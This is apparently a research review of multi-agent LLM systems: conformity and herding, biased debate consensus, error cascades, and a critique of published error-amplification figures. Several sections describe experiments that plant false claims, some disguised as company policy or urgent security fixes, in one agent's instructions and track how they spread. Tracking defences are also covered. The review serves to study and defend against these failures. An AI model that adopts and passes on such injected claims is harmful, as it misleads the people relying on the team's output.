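Chance matters more in small groups, where a word that happens to come up in the first few encounters soon fills every agent's memory. In a large group, early accidents average out, and even a slight bias toward one word decides the outcome. Beyond a threshold size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for the Qwen model with "Black" and "White".

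Flint and colleagues explain the large groups with an equation for the share of agents that have each memory:

rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where xₖ is the share with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The equation predicts which word large groups choose, and explains why large Llama groups never agreed on "less" or "more": neither kind of agreement is stable. However, the equation and the simulations use the same table of probabilities, so their match is a check on the mathematics. The evidence about real models comes from a separate comparison, in which groups that called the model directly behaved much like the simulated ones.

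"Misalignment" in the paper's title refers to a group departing from its members' preferences, not from human values. Both words are worth the same points, so the group's choice reflects a bias rather than a mistake.

### How a majority keeps itself in place

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked when a group can remain stuck on an opinion that its members do not favour. Each group consisted of 50 copies of one model, which chose between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one agent saw a list of the other 49 agents' current opinions and stated which opinion it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps or of its own previous opinion. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including a few harmless pairs such as cats and dogs.

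Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The researchers measured how often a model chose A at each value of m, and found that nearly all the curves fitted

probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h its bias towards A. A group can stay trapped on the opinion it does not favour if β is greater than 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

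√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this threshold is 0.27.

A model with β = 2 and h = 0.2 is just inside the threshold. When its peers are evenly divided, it chooses A 69% of the time. When 90% of them support B, it chooses A only 8% of the time, so the majority for B grows to about 94% and stays there. With h = 0.3, the model chooses A 77% of the time when its peers are evenly divided. If 90% of the group starts out supporting B, B loses a few supporters at each stage, and the group eventually moves to A.

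More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the threshold for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the less favoured side. The threshold separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from the pairs whose groups returned to the favoured one. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers can also predict cascades of shared posts from a single agent if they measure that agent in its social context.

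Groups do not usually settle on the less favoured opinion without outside influence. If 50 agents each choose A 69% of the time, a large majority for B will practically never arise by chance, and a group that starts evenly divided moves to A. In one test, researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported the less favoured opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group stayed on that opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. For the pair "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

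Larger models tended to have a higher β than smaller ones in the same family, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. In BenchForm, by contrast, larger models resisted wrong peers better, probably because its questions have right answers and larger models more often answer them correctly. When the only information in the prompt is what others think, a larger model may pick up that information more reliably.

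### Biased consensus in debates

Both of those experiments differ from the debates that developers use to improve answers. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, adapted the same mathematics to them. In her simplest tasks, agents chose between two symbols or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of duties. They followed the usual debate procedure, but saw only one another's choices, without reasons. With m now the lead of one option over the other, her update rule is

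next m = tanh[(λ × z × m + h) / T] + noise,

where λ is conformity, z is the number of peers an agent sees, h is the model's own leaning, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In a very large group, a small leaning grows into near-unanimity once λz/T exceeds about 1. In a debate among ten or so agents, chance blurs this threshold into a gradual change.

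The debates followed this pattern. At low temperatures, agents locked into a biased consensus within a few rounds. The equation also reproduced the course of debates among copies of Llama 3.1 405B. The same happened in two more realistic tasks. When groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios, they concentrated on American companies, and groups that judged replies from different models favoured those from their own. In both tasks, the groups also performed worse at low temperatures.

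However, low temperature creates agreement even without interaction. With λ at zero and h at 0.1, an isolated agent chooses its favourite 55% of the time at T = 1 but 88% at T = 0.1. A strong consensus at low temperature is therefore partly a shared error. Growth in bias from the first round, when agents answer alone, to the last is better evidence of herding. Okawa's fitted λ was also negative for the GPT models, which would mean that they moved away from their peers. If so, conformity can't explain the consensus that GPT-4.1 Nano reached.

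De Marzo and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 had almost no effect, although Okawa's rule implies that it should weaken the majority's pull by a factor of five. Their study shuffled the lists of peers, which may explain the difference because shuffling makes the model's choices vary for reasons that temperature does not control. Whatever the reason, raising the temperature does not reliably reduce herding.

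### What mixing different agents achieved

Mixing different models reduced herding to some extent, as one might expect if copies share errors and reinforce one another's preferences. Okawa ran groups of three with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek. Groups of copies ended with an average lead of up to 0.7 for one option (a split of 85% to 15%), compared with up to 0.5 (75% to 25%) in mixed groups. She predicted the mixed-group results from parameters estimated only on groups of copies, which is a stricter test of the equation than fitting it to those results. Mixing agents with slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the portfolio and judging tasks.

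Mixing models has limits as a remedy, because it works either by diluting the more conformist agents or by combining models whose biases point in opposite directions. In the equation, if half the agents have λz/T = 1.5, enough to lock in by themselves, and half have 0.3, the average is 0.9 and the mixed group does not lock in. But a group of only the less conformist agents would be safer still. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across their 100 topics, especially within a family, so mixing them would cancel out less bias.

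Using judges from different model families seems to do little to reduce shared errors. The nine judges in Kohli's panel came from seven families, and errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different ones (0.44 versus 0.39). Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of voters from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

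### Opinion games and working teams

Herding should be less severe in a working team than in these groups. Some answers to a team's task are usually better than others, and its members can exchange reasons, consult documents or run code. The agents in the opinion experiment had no evidence except other agents' opinions and no record of their own, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Flint and colleagues also tested a version of the naming game in which agents gave short justifications, and group size mattered in much the same way. However, those agents were choosing between arbitrary words, so their justifications gave the other agents no evidence to check.

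Working teams are also smaller, typically with three to five subagents that report to one lead agent rather than 50 agents that can all see each other. In a small team, chance has more influence on which answer gets ahead, so the sharp thresholds from the theory are less useful for predicting any single run.

The equations may still describe part of what happens in a team if h stands for how strongly agents are drawn to the right answer. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group that starts evenly divided ends up with about 99% of its members right, although each member would be right only 69% of the time if its peers were evenly divided. If more than about 72% of members start out wrong, the group ends up 94% wrong. Conformity thus amplifies whichever side is far enough ahead. A vote among isolated agents would also succeed in the first case, so conformity makes that group no more accurate than voting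 would, and in the second case it makes the error harder to correct later.

Experiments on questions with right answers are a better guide to how much this matters in practice. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of small models on difficult mathematics and exam questions. Agents that corrected their own answers in isolation did better than agents that debated without further guidance. But most of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues collected started without a correct majority, which suggests that shared errors, or questions that were too hard, contributed more to those failures than herding did.

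## How one agent's error spreads to the others

An error cascade, unlike a shared error, starts with one agent and reaches the others through that agent's messages. Long tasks can also fail without a cascade or a shared error, simply because there are more chances to make a mistake.

### Accumulation and spread

Suppose ten agents each complete one step of a task, and each has a 5% chance of making an error whatever the others do. The chance of at least one error is

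1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. This is error accumulation, and the chance is the same if a single agent does all ten steps at that error rate. If a check at each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one uncorrected error falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

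Now suppose a second team in which only the first agent can introduce an error, again with a 5% chance, and every later agent builds on it, so either all ten outputs are wrong or none is. Both teams average half a wrong output per run, but the first has an error in 40% of its runs and the second in only 5%. An average error count therefore can't distinguish errors that agents make separately from an error that spreads between them.

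Many studies of cascades plant an error in one agent and follow it through the team to test whether receiving an error makes agents err more often. Recorded runs don't settle this, because a hard task can make several agents err independently.

### A model of spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. They follow one claim, for instance that a program needs a certain version of a software library. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. The model has four parts:

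- **The graph** records which agents read which others' messages.
- **β** is the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim makes the reader adopt it in the next round. Each such agent counts as a separate exposure, so with β = 0.3, two exposures give a chance of 1 − 0.7² = 51%.
- **δ** is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, because it forgets, checks or corrects it.
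- **sᵢ** is the probability that agent i currently holds the claim.

Each round updates these probabilities:

next sᵢ = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ)],

where the product Π runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it and adopted it from at least one of the others.

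In an example with three agents, A, B and C, each agent reads the other two. A starts with the false claim, β is 0.3 and δ is 0.2.

1. After one round, A still holds the claim with a probability of 80%, and B and C each hold it with a probability of 30%.
2. After two rounds, B's probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3)] = 46%. C's is the same, and A's is 67%.

The average across the team rises from 33% to 47%, then 53%, and eventually settles at about 63%. If agents correct themselves more often (δ = 0.7), the average falls from 33% to 30%, then 21%, and the claim dies out.

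The threshold between these outcomes is

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the graph, measures how strongly the connections feed a claim back into the team. It is n − 1 when n agents all read one another, so it is 2 in the example, and β × ρ is 0.6. That is above a δ of 0.2 and below one of 0.7. For an orchestrator with k workers, ρ is √k.

For a one-way chain, ρ is zero because no agent ever gets its own claim back. This is below the threshold, so the claim can't sustain itself, but it may still pass through the whole chain once. If each agent accepts it with a probability of 95%, it reaches the fourth agent 86% of the time, and by then the work is finished. The threshold therefore doesn't help in judging a simple pipeline.

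Treating each exposure to a peer's answer as separate may also underestimate the effect of agreement. In the four-peer experiment by Hao and colleagues, 14% of agents ended up right when one peer was right, and 61% did when two were. If each right peer had a separate 14% chance of bringing an agent to the right answer, two would succeed only 26% of the time. The comparison is rough because the other peers' answers also differed between the two cases.

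Xie and colleagues tested the model on teams of five agents over five rounds. They planted a meaningless codeword and counted the agents that repeated it exactly. The fitted curves followed the observed averages closely, but each curve had two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four points. Agents can also repeat a codeword without believing it, so the test provides little evidence about how they judge false claims.

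### A planted claim in six frameworks

For their main experiment, Xie and colleagues added a plausible but outdated notice about a data source to one agent's standing instructions. They ran teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. Every agent adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain.

The topology determined how the claim spread. In chains, it spread one agent at a time. In teams with an orchestrator, it reached the workers once the orchestrator had adopted it, and in group chats, it reached every agent within three messages.

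The teams' reviewer agents also adopted the claim. They may have had nothing to check it against. LangChain's reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced, and CrewAI's did not read the other workers' messages directly.

The result also depends heavily on where the claim came from. Developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent had good reason to accept the notice. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted an undisguised false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final product in at most 12% of runs in 17 of 18 combinations of framework and task. Claims disguised as company policy or urgent security fixes did so in at least 77% of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

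In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, the claim reached all agents when it started with the orchestrator. When it started with a worker, it reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues conclude that an error is most dangerous when it starts with the orchestrator, but that the orchestrator also limits the spread of errors from workers.

The barrier may be weaker than these figures suggest. One agent is already 25% of a team of four, so if the rates are shares of such a team, the worker with the false instructions often failed to adopt the claim itself. LangGraph's orchestrator activates one worker at a time and may never have activated that one. With three workers, the model predicts that early spread from the orchestrator should be 1.7 times as strong as from a worker, not six to ten times.

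To study timing, Xie and colleagues corrected the error at the second, fourth or sixth step. By then the team had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds" of work that contained the error. They call this consensus inertia and argue that later corrections meet more resistance because they conflict with the work built on it. That is plausible, but the measure counts erroneous work produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction succeeded immediately. A better test would compare how often the final product is right after early and late corrections.

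### When errors shrink

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors tended to shrink along a chain of agents. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on topics such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on how poorly its claims matched reference facts and on the verdict of a language-model judge.

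The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues divide the last agent's score by the first agent's to get an "amplification factor", which was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. A factor above 1 would have meant that errors grew. The factor compares agents within a chain, not a team with a single-agent baseline.

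However, the agents were different models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, because each model's average matches the average for its position. If Llama's answers scored better anyway, the score would have fallen even without any correction. A smaller set of results, in which the order varied, helps to separate the effect of correction from differences between the models.

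| Who wrote the final answer | Hallucination score |
|---|---|
| A single agent, without revision | 0.42 |
| A single model that revised its own answer | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.3, after the other two models | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3, after the other two models | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-70B, after the other two models | 0.27 |

GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, so reading earlier answers probably helped. Some of that gain may come from revising, since the single model reached 0.37 with revision alone. The rest of the fall, from 0.33 to 0.27, depends on which model answered last.

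A lower hallucination score also did not mean a more accurate answer. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. It was higher when GPT-5.3 went last (about 0.79) than when Llama did (about 0.77), even though the hallucination score was lower with Llama last.

Changes to individual claims help to explain this. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked claims from one answer to the next and found that agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as false as before, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, agents spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. An agent can therefore lower the score by saying less, and the average can improve while one harmful claim survives to the end.

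The two experiments differ in whether the later agents' training could help them correct the error. A model can use its training to correct a false statement about photosynthesis, especially if it also sees the original question, but no model could have learned in training whether a team's data source had moved. The measurements differ too, because Xie and colleagues followed a single claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned chains with planted errors, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but they report no separate results for those chains.

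### Errors that change form

An error may become harder to recognise as agents work on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four agents that analyse company accounts. A researcher, the only agent that sees the official filings, extracts figures from them. An analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency.

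In one example, Boeing's true cost of sales was $63.1 billion, but the analyst agent received a figure of $71.2 billion and used it to calculate an 8.3% increase. The writer agent then attributed the increase to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer agent approved the analysis, calling it well structured. By then, correcting the original figure would not have been enough, because the percentage and the explanation were also wrong.

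Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher agent's output. GPT-4o, without access to the right figures, detected 72.0% of them in that output and 50.9% in the final report. Most of the decline came at the first two handoffs, where agents turned the numbers into calculations and then into prose. In a separate run without checks, 60.7% of the false numbers remained at the end. This is well below the near-total spread Xie and colleagues found, even though the later agents could not consult the source.

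An error that survives in one agent's work may not change the team's answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced factual errors into six team designs, including chains, votes and debates. The teams answered questions that require facts from several documents. An error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same error given to all agents through their shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

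The larger loss is closer to a shared error than to a cascade, because the agents could get the error from a common source without getting it from one another. For question-answering teams like these, a bad common source was much more dangerous than one misinformed agent.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error. Their analysis can therefore distinguish agents that dampen errors from agents that amplify them, whereas Xie and colleagues use the same β and δ for every agent in a team.

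### Tracking claims between agents

Because errors change form, Xie and colleagues propose a program that checks messages before they reach the next agent. It keeps a record of every claim, where it came from and which other claims support or contradict it. When an agent sends a message, the program

1. splits the message into individual claims;
2. passes on claims that follow from ones it has already confirmed;
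3. blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones, and returns them to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite them;
4. treats the remaining claims as uncertain. In the cheapest mode it forwards them with a warning, in the middle mode it verifies only those from influential agents such as an orchestrator, and in the strictest mode it verifies them all.

The researchers tested this on three frameworks, with plain and disguised false claims. The table shows how often the final product was free of the planted claim, how often it was also usable, and how many tokens the agents used per usable product.

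| Method | Free of the claim | Also usable | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Tracking, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Tracking, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Tracking, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Whole-message safety filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

The safety filter replaced any suspicious message with a placeholder, which usually kept the claim out but ruined the work. Tracking avoided this by removing individual claims. The program had to block false claims to be effective. When it only identified them, 3.1% of products were free of the claim, about the same as with no defence (2.2%).

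The tests favoured tracking in one respect, because the program verified uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A real team would often lack such a reference. If the program then confirmed an early error by mistake, that error would count as evidence against correct claims.

The fitted model also suggests that tracking slowed the claim without stopping it. In LangGraph, the mode with the least overhead cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, but the estimated δ was zero, so β × ρ was still above the threshold. The claim had reached 18% of agents when the runs ended, compared with 80% without tracking, and under the model it would have kept spreading in longer runs.

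Singh and Pawar tested a simpler remedy, in which a program checked the numbers in each agent's output against reference figures and told the next agent about any corrections. When the program checked every handoff, 16.2% of the false numbers survived, compared with 58.4% when it checked only the final report. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. A fair comparison would have let an agent revise the report after the final check.

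The first check caught 75.4% of the false numbers. The two later checks raised the total only to 76.9%, because they mostly flagged errors that the first had already caught. Singh and Pawar multiply the three escape rates to predict that 10.6% of errors should survive, but this assumes that the checks catch errors independently. In a third of the cases that were caught, the next agent left out the false number without putting in the right one.

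### Planted and natural errors

When researchers plant an error, they know exactly where it started, but agents may treat it differently from errors they make themselves. Some features of planted errors make them spread more easily. Researchers usually introduce them early and choose claims that matter to the task, whereas many natural errors are irrelevant to what follows. A notice in an agent's instructions also carries more authority than another agent's mistake, as the contrast with plain messages suggests.

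Other features make planted errors easier to stop. Singh and Pawar changed most numbers by 15% to 40%. They did not test errors below 5%, which they acknowledge may be more common in some fields and harder to catch. A mistake made by one copy of a model will probably look more plausible to other copies than a number changed at random. A planted number can also clash with the text around it, while an agent that makes its own mistake tends to write the rest of its message to fit.

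A similar problem arises with single agents. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that changes an agent's request to a tool after the agent has written it, for instance by replacing London with Manchester. The agent can notice that the results are for the wrong city because it asked for London. If the agent had misread the task and asked for Manchester itself, the results would match its request and it would not notice the mistake.

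Recorded failures show that natural errors spread between agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors in 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the team then acted on it. In 90% of the runs by one of the teams, Magentic-One, the trace contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it.

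Some kinds of error also took longer to surface than others. In one collection of failed runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread results after a median of 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. Most experiments plant false facts, so they may miss the errors that stay hidden longest. But a collection of failed runs leaves out the errors that agents caught in time, so it can't show how often unplanted errors spread.

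Measuring spread also requires distinguishing messages that accept the false claim from those that only mention it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had instructions that named the wrong destination. When a teammate reported this error, the automatic judge counted the report as a hallucination, so an agent that had noticed the mistake appeared to have adopted it. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding messages that mention the claim only to reject it.

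A better experiment would start from errors agents made on their own. Researchers could rerun the team many times from each error, leaving it in for some runs and correcting it in others, and compare the later agents' mistakes. The sample would have to include errors from successful runs, because those are the most likely to have died out.

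## How much error a team adds to a single agent's

To find out whether a team fails more often than a single agent would, researchers calculate error amplification, which is the team's error divided by the single agent's. Following a planted error through a team can only show that the error spread. The best-known figures come from Kim and colleagues, who reported in December 2025 that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. Yet in the same experiments, independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents, and centralised teams failed about the same number as single agents.

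### Gains and losses on six benchmarks

The first version of the paper covered 180 configurations, each combining one model and one benchmark with either a single agent or one of the four topologies. A 2026 revision extended this to 260. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most teams had three working agents. On all six benchmarks, an agent has to act, look at the result and act again:

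- **Finance-Agent:** 50 questions for an entry-level financial analyst.
- **BrowseComp-Plus:** 100 searches for information spread over several websites.
- **PlanCraft:** 100 tasks that involve crafting items in the game Minecraft.
- **WorkBench:** 100 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, with 16 tools.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** 20 real software bugs to fix.
- **Terminal-Bench:** 20 tasks on a computer's command line.

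The table shows the average share of tasks completed. A few entries are approximate because they come from published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| WorkBench | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
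| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but individual results ranged widely. Centralised teams on Finance-Agent had the largest gain, at 28 percentage points, or 80.8% of the single agent's score, and independent teams on PlanCraft had the largest loss, at 40 points, or 70%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the work divides. In Finance-Agent, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so agents cannot split up the steps. This explanation is plausible, but their attempt to quantify it fails. They score each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and estimate that teams stop being worthwhile at about 0.40. Finance-Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419,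 yet their results were opposite. The scores also partly reflect how teams performed, so they are unsuitable for predicting team performance.

Combining stronger and weaker models did not generally help. On BrowseComp-Plus, mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2.0 points higher.

### The 45% threshold

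The paper's most practical claim is that teams stop paying once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the results of all the configurations. As Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, explain, two of its terms determine the threshold. In simplified form,

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × b,

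where b is how far the single agent's success rate lies above the sample average, measured in standard deviations. The effect is zero when b = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The 45% threshold is close to the average single-agent score on the six benchmarks. Since teams roughly broke even overall, any downward-sloping line fitted to these results would cross zero near that average. A sample of easier tasks on which teams also broke even would have given a higher threshold, so the 45% figure may depend more on which tasks were sampled than on how teams work.

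The evidence for the slope is also weaker than it looks. The threshold depends on the term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. That term's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 in an analysis that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the saturation their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, but that value is for the single agent's score alone. It shows that tasks that are easier for single agents are also easier for teams.

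A single agent's score does not by itself predict whether a team will do better or worse. Single agents succeeded between 32% and 35% of the time on Finance-Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench. Compared with single agents, centralised teams scored 28 points higher on Finance-Agent, about the same on BrowseComp-Plus and 7 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

The rule did better in a test on 16 combinations of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, correctly predicting whether a team would help in 15 of them. This test used whichever of the four teams scored best. If the four teams' scores are averaged instead, the published results agree with the rule in 13 of the 16 combinations.

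Luck could account for part of this success, because each score rests on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. Suppose a single agent and a team would both succeed 45% of the time in the long run. The team will probably appear to do worse if the single agent has a lucky run and scores 60%, and better if the single agent has an unlucky run and scores 30%. The rule would then seem to hold even though the two were equally good. Scores are also capped at 100%, so a team can improve on an agent that scores 80% by at most 20 points.

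*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a hierarchy of agents approaches a fixed level of performance, after which adding agents helps little unless communication improves or the agents' errors become less correlated. This supports diminishing returns but not the figure of 45%.

### Why 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates

The first version of the paper defined error amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. The paper's average success rates rule out this meaning for its own figures. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and so failed in 53.4%. A team that failed every task would have a ratio of

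1 / 0.534 = 1.87.

No team can fail more than 100% of the time, so neither 17.2 nor 4.4 is possible. A ratio of 17.2 would require a single agent that failed less than 6% of the time. The actual ratios follow from the success rates:

| | Tasks completed | Failure rate divided by the single agent's | Amplification reported from traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 | 17.2 |
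| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 52.3 / 53.4 = 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 54.8 / 53.4 = 1.03 | 5.1 |

These success rates are the same in both versions of the paper, so they appear to cover only the original four benchmarks. On the two benchmarks added in the revision, independent teams failed 1.16 times as often as single agents (SWE-bench Verified) and 0.99 times as often (Terminal-Bench). Even on PlanCraft, where they did worst, they failed 1.9 times as often.

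The revision distinguishes two measures. Task-level amplification is the ratio of failures and comes to about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly more than the average success rates imply. The figures from 4.4 to 17.2 are for trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the agents' traces. The number that made the paper well known therefore measures errors in the agents' intermediate work, which may never reach the final answer.

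Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, shows how the two measures can become confused. The paper cites the 180-configuration version and describes 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of the team's error to the single agent's. That was the definition in the version it cites, so the misreading is understandable. Banu uses the figures to support a theorem about teams that fail if any member makes an undetected error. If each of n agents independently errs with probability p,

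amplification = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p,

which can never exceed n. For three agents with a 10% error rate, it is 0.271 / 0.1 = 2.71. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, it falls to 1.43.

Banu warns against treating the published figures as estimates of the theorem's quantities, and claims only that they support its prediction that independent teams do worse than centralised ones. But the theorem limits the ratio for three agents to 3, so the reported ratio of 17.2 should have raised doubts. With the single agents' actual failure rate of 53.4%, the formula gives a ratio of 1.68 for three agents, compared with an observed 1.18. The average failure rates do follow the predicted order, but the ratios are 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones, much closer together than the reported 17.2 and 4.4. The order reverses on Terminal-Bench, where independent teams completed more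 tasks than centralised ones.

### Fewer factual errors in teams that check

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors, and their counts are hard to reconcile with a 17-fold or even fourfold amplification. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance-Agent. Independent teams made only 4.6% more than single agents.

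The rates of particular mistakes fit this pattern. Single agents left out previously established information at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Contradictions were also less common in centralised teams. Hybrid teams, however, made more numerical errors than single agents, and they failed to communicate or divide work properly at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

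Centralised teams made fewer factual errors than single agents but completed about the same share of tasks overall, 46.3% compared with 46.6%. A team can avoid false statements and still fail a task because it runs out of steps or chooses the wrong tool.

Trace-level amplification does not predict success well either. It had no significant effect by itself in the revised regression (p = 0.66). The first version reported that amplified errors did more damage when agents had many tools (p = 0.007), but this effect was not significant in the larger dataset (p = 0.33). Higher amplification was still associated with lower success where single agents were already strong. But Kim and colleagues assigned each topology a single trace-level value and used it on every benchmark. With only five values, the regression cannot separate the effect of amplified errors from other differences between the topologies,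 such as the number of turns they take.

### Coordination overhead under small budgets

The coordination overhead is the percentage increase in turns over a single agent, and it ranged from 58% to 515%. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, independent teams 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3.

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, or about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team. Some of the damage they attribute to coordination may therefore come from giving agents too few tokens per turn to reason well. A larger budget might reduce that damage, although a single agent could also use the extra tokens.

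The budgets were also only approximately matched, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) classifies them that way. The published figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents, so the match cannot have covered all the text that agents read and wrote. The caps on steps may not have been equal either, since the paper's appendix lists a limit of 10 for single agents, while the settings for centralised teams allow their workers up to 45 in total. Both differences favoured the teams, so they do not explain why teams did no better on average, and teams might have done worse in a strictly matched comparison.

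Kim and colleagues infer from the growth in turns that teams hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents. Their formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, but they fitted it to averages from very small teams. When they tested larger teams on BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The limit may also apply only to teams that communicate in certain ways. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents with a design in which agents publish their findings to a shared store and never wait for one another, although the conventional teams in that study had diminishing or negative returns as they grew.

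### How well the formula predicts

The full regression explains 37.3% of the variation in held-out success rates, down from 51.3% in the four-benchmark version. The simplest model in the comparison explains 36.0%, so the coordination measures, including error amplification, add very little. Kim and colleagues report that their formula picks the best topology for 87% of held-out configurations, but those configurations come from the same benchmarks as the ones used to fit it.

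A harder test used three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent team | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised team | 48% | 44% | 48% |
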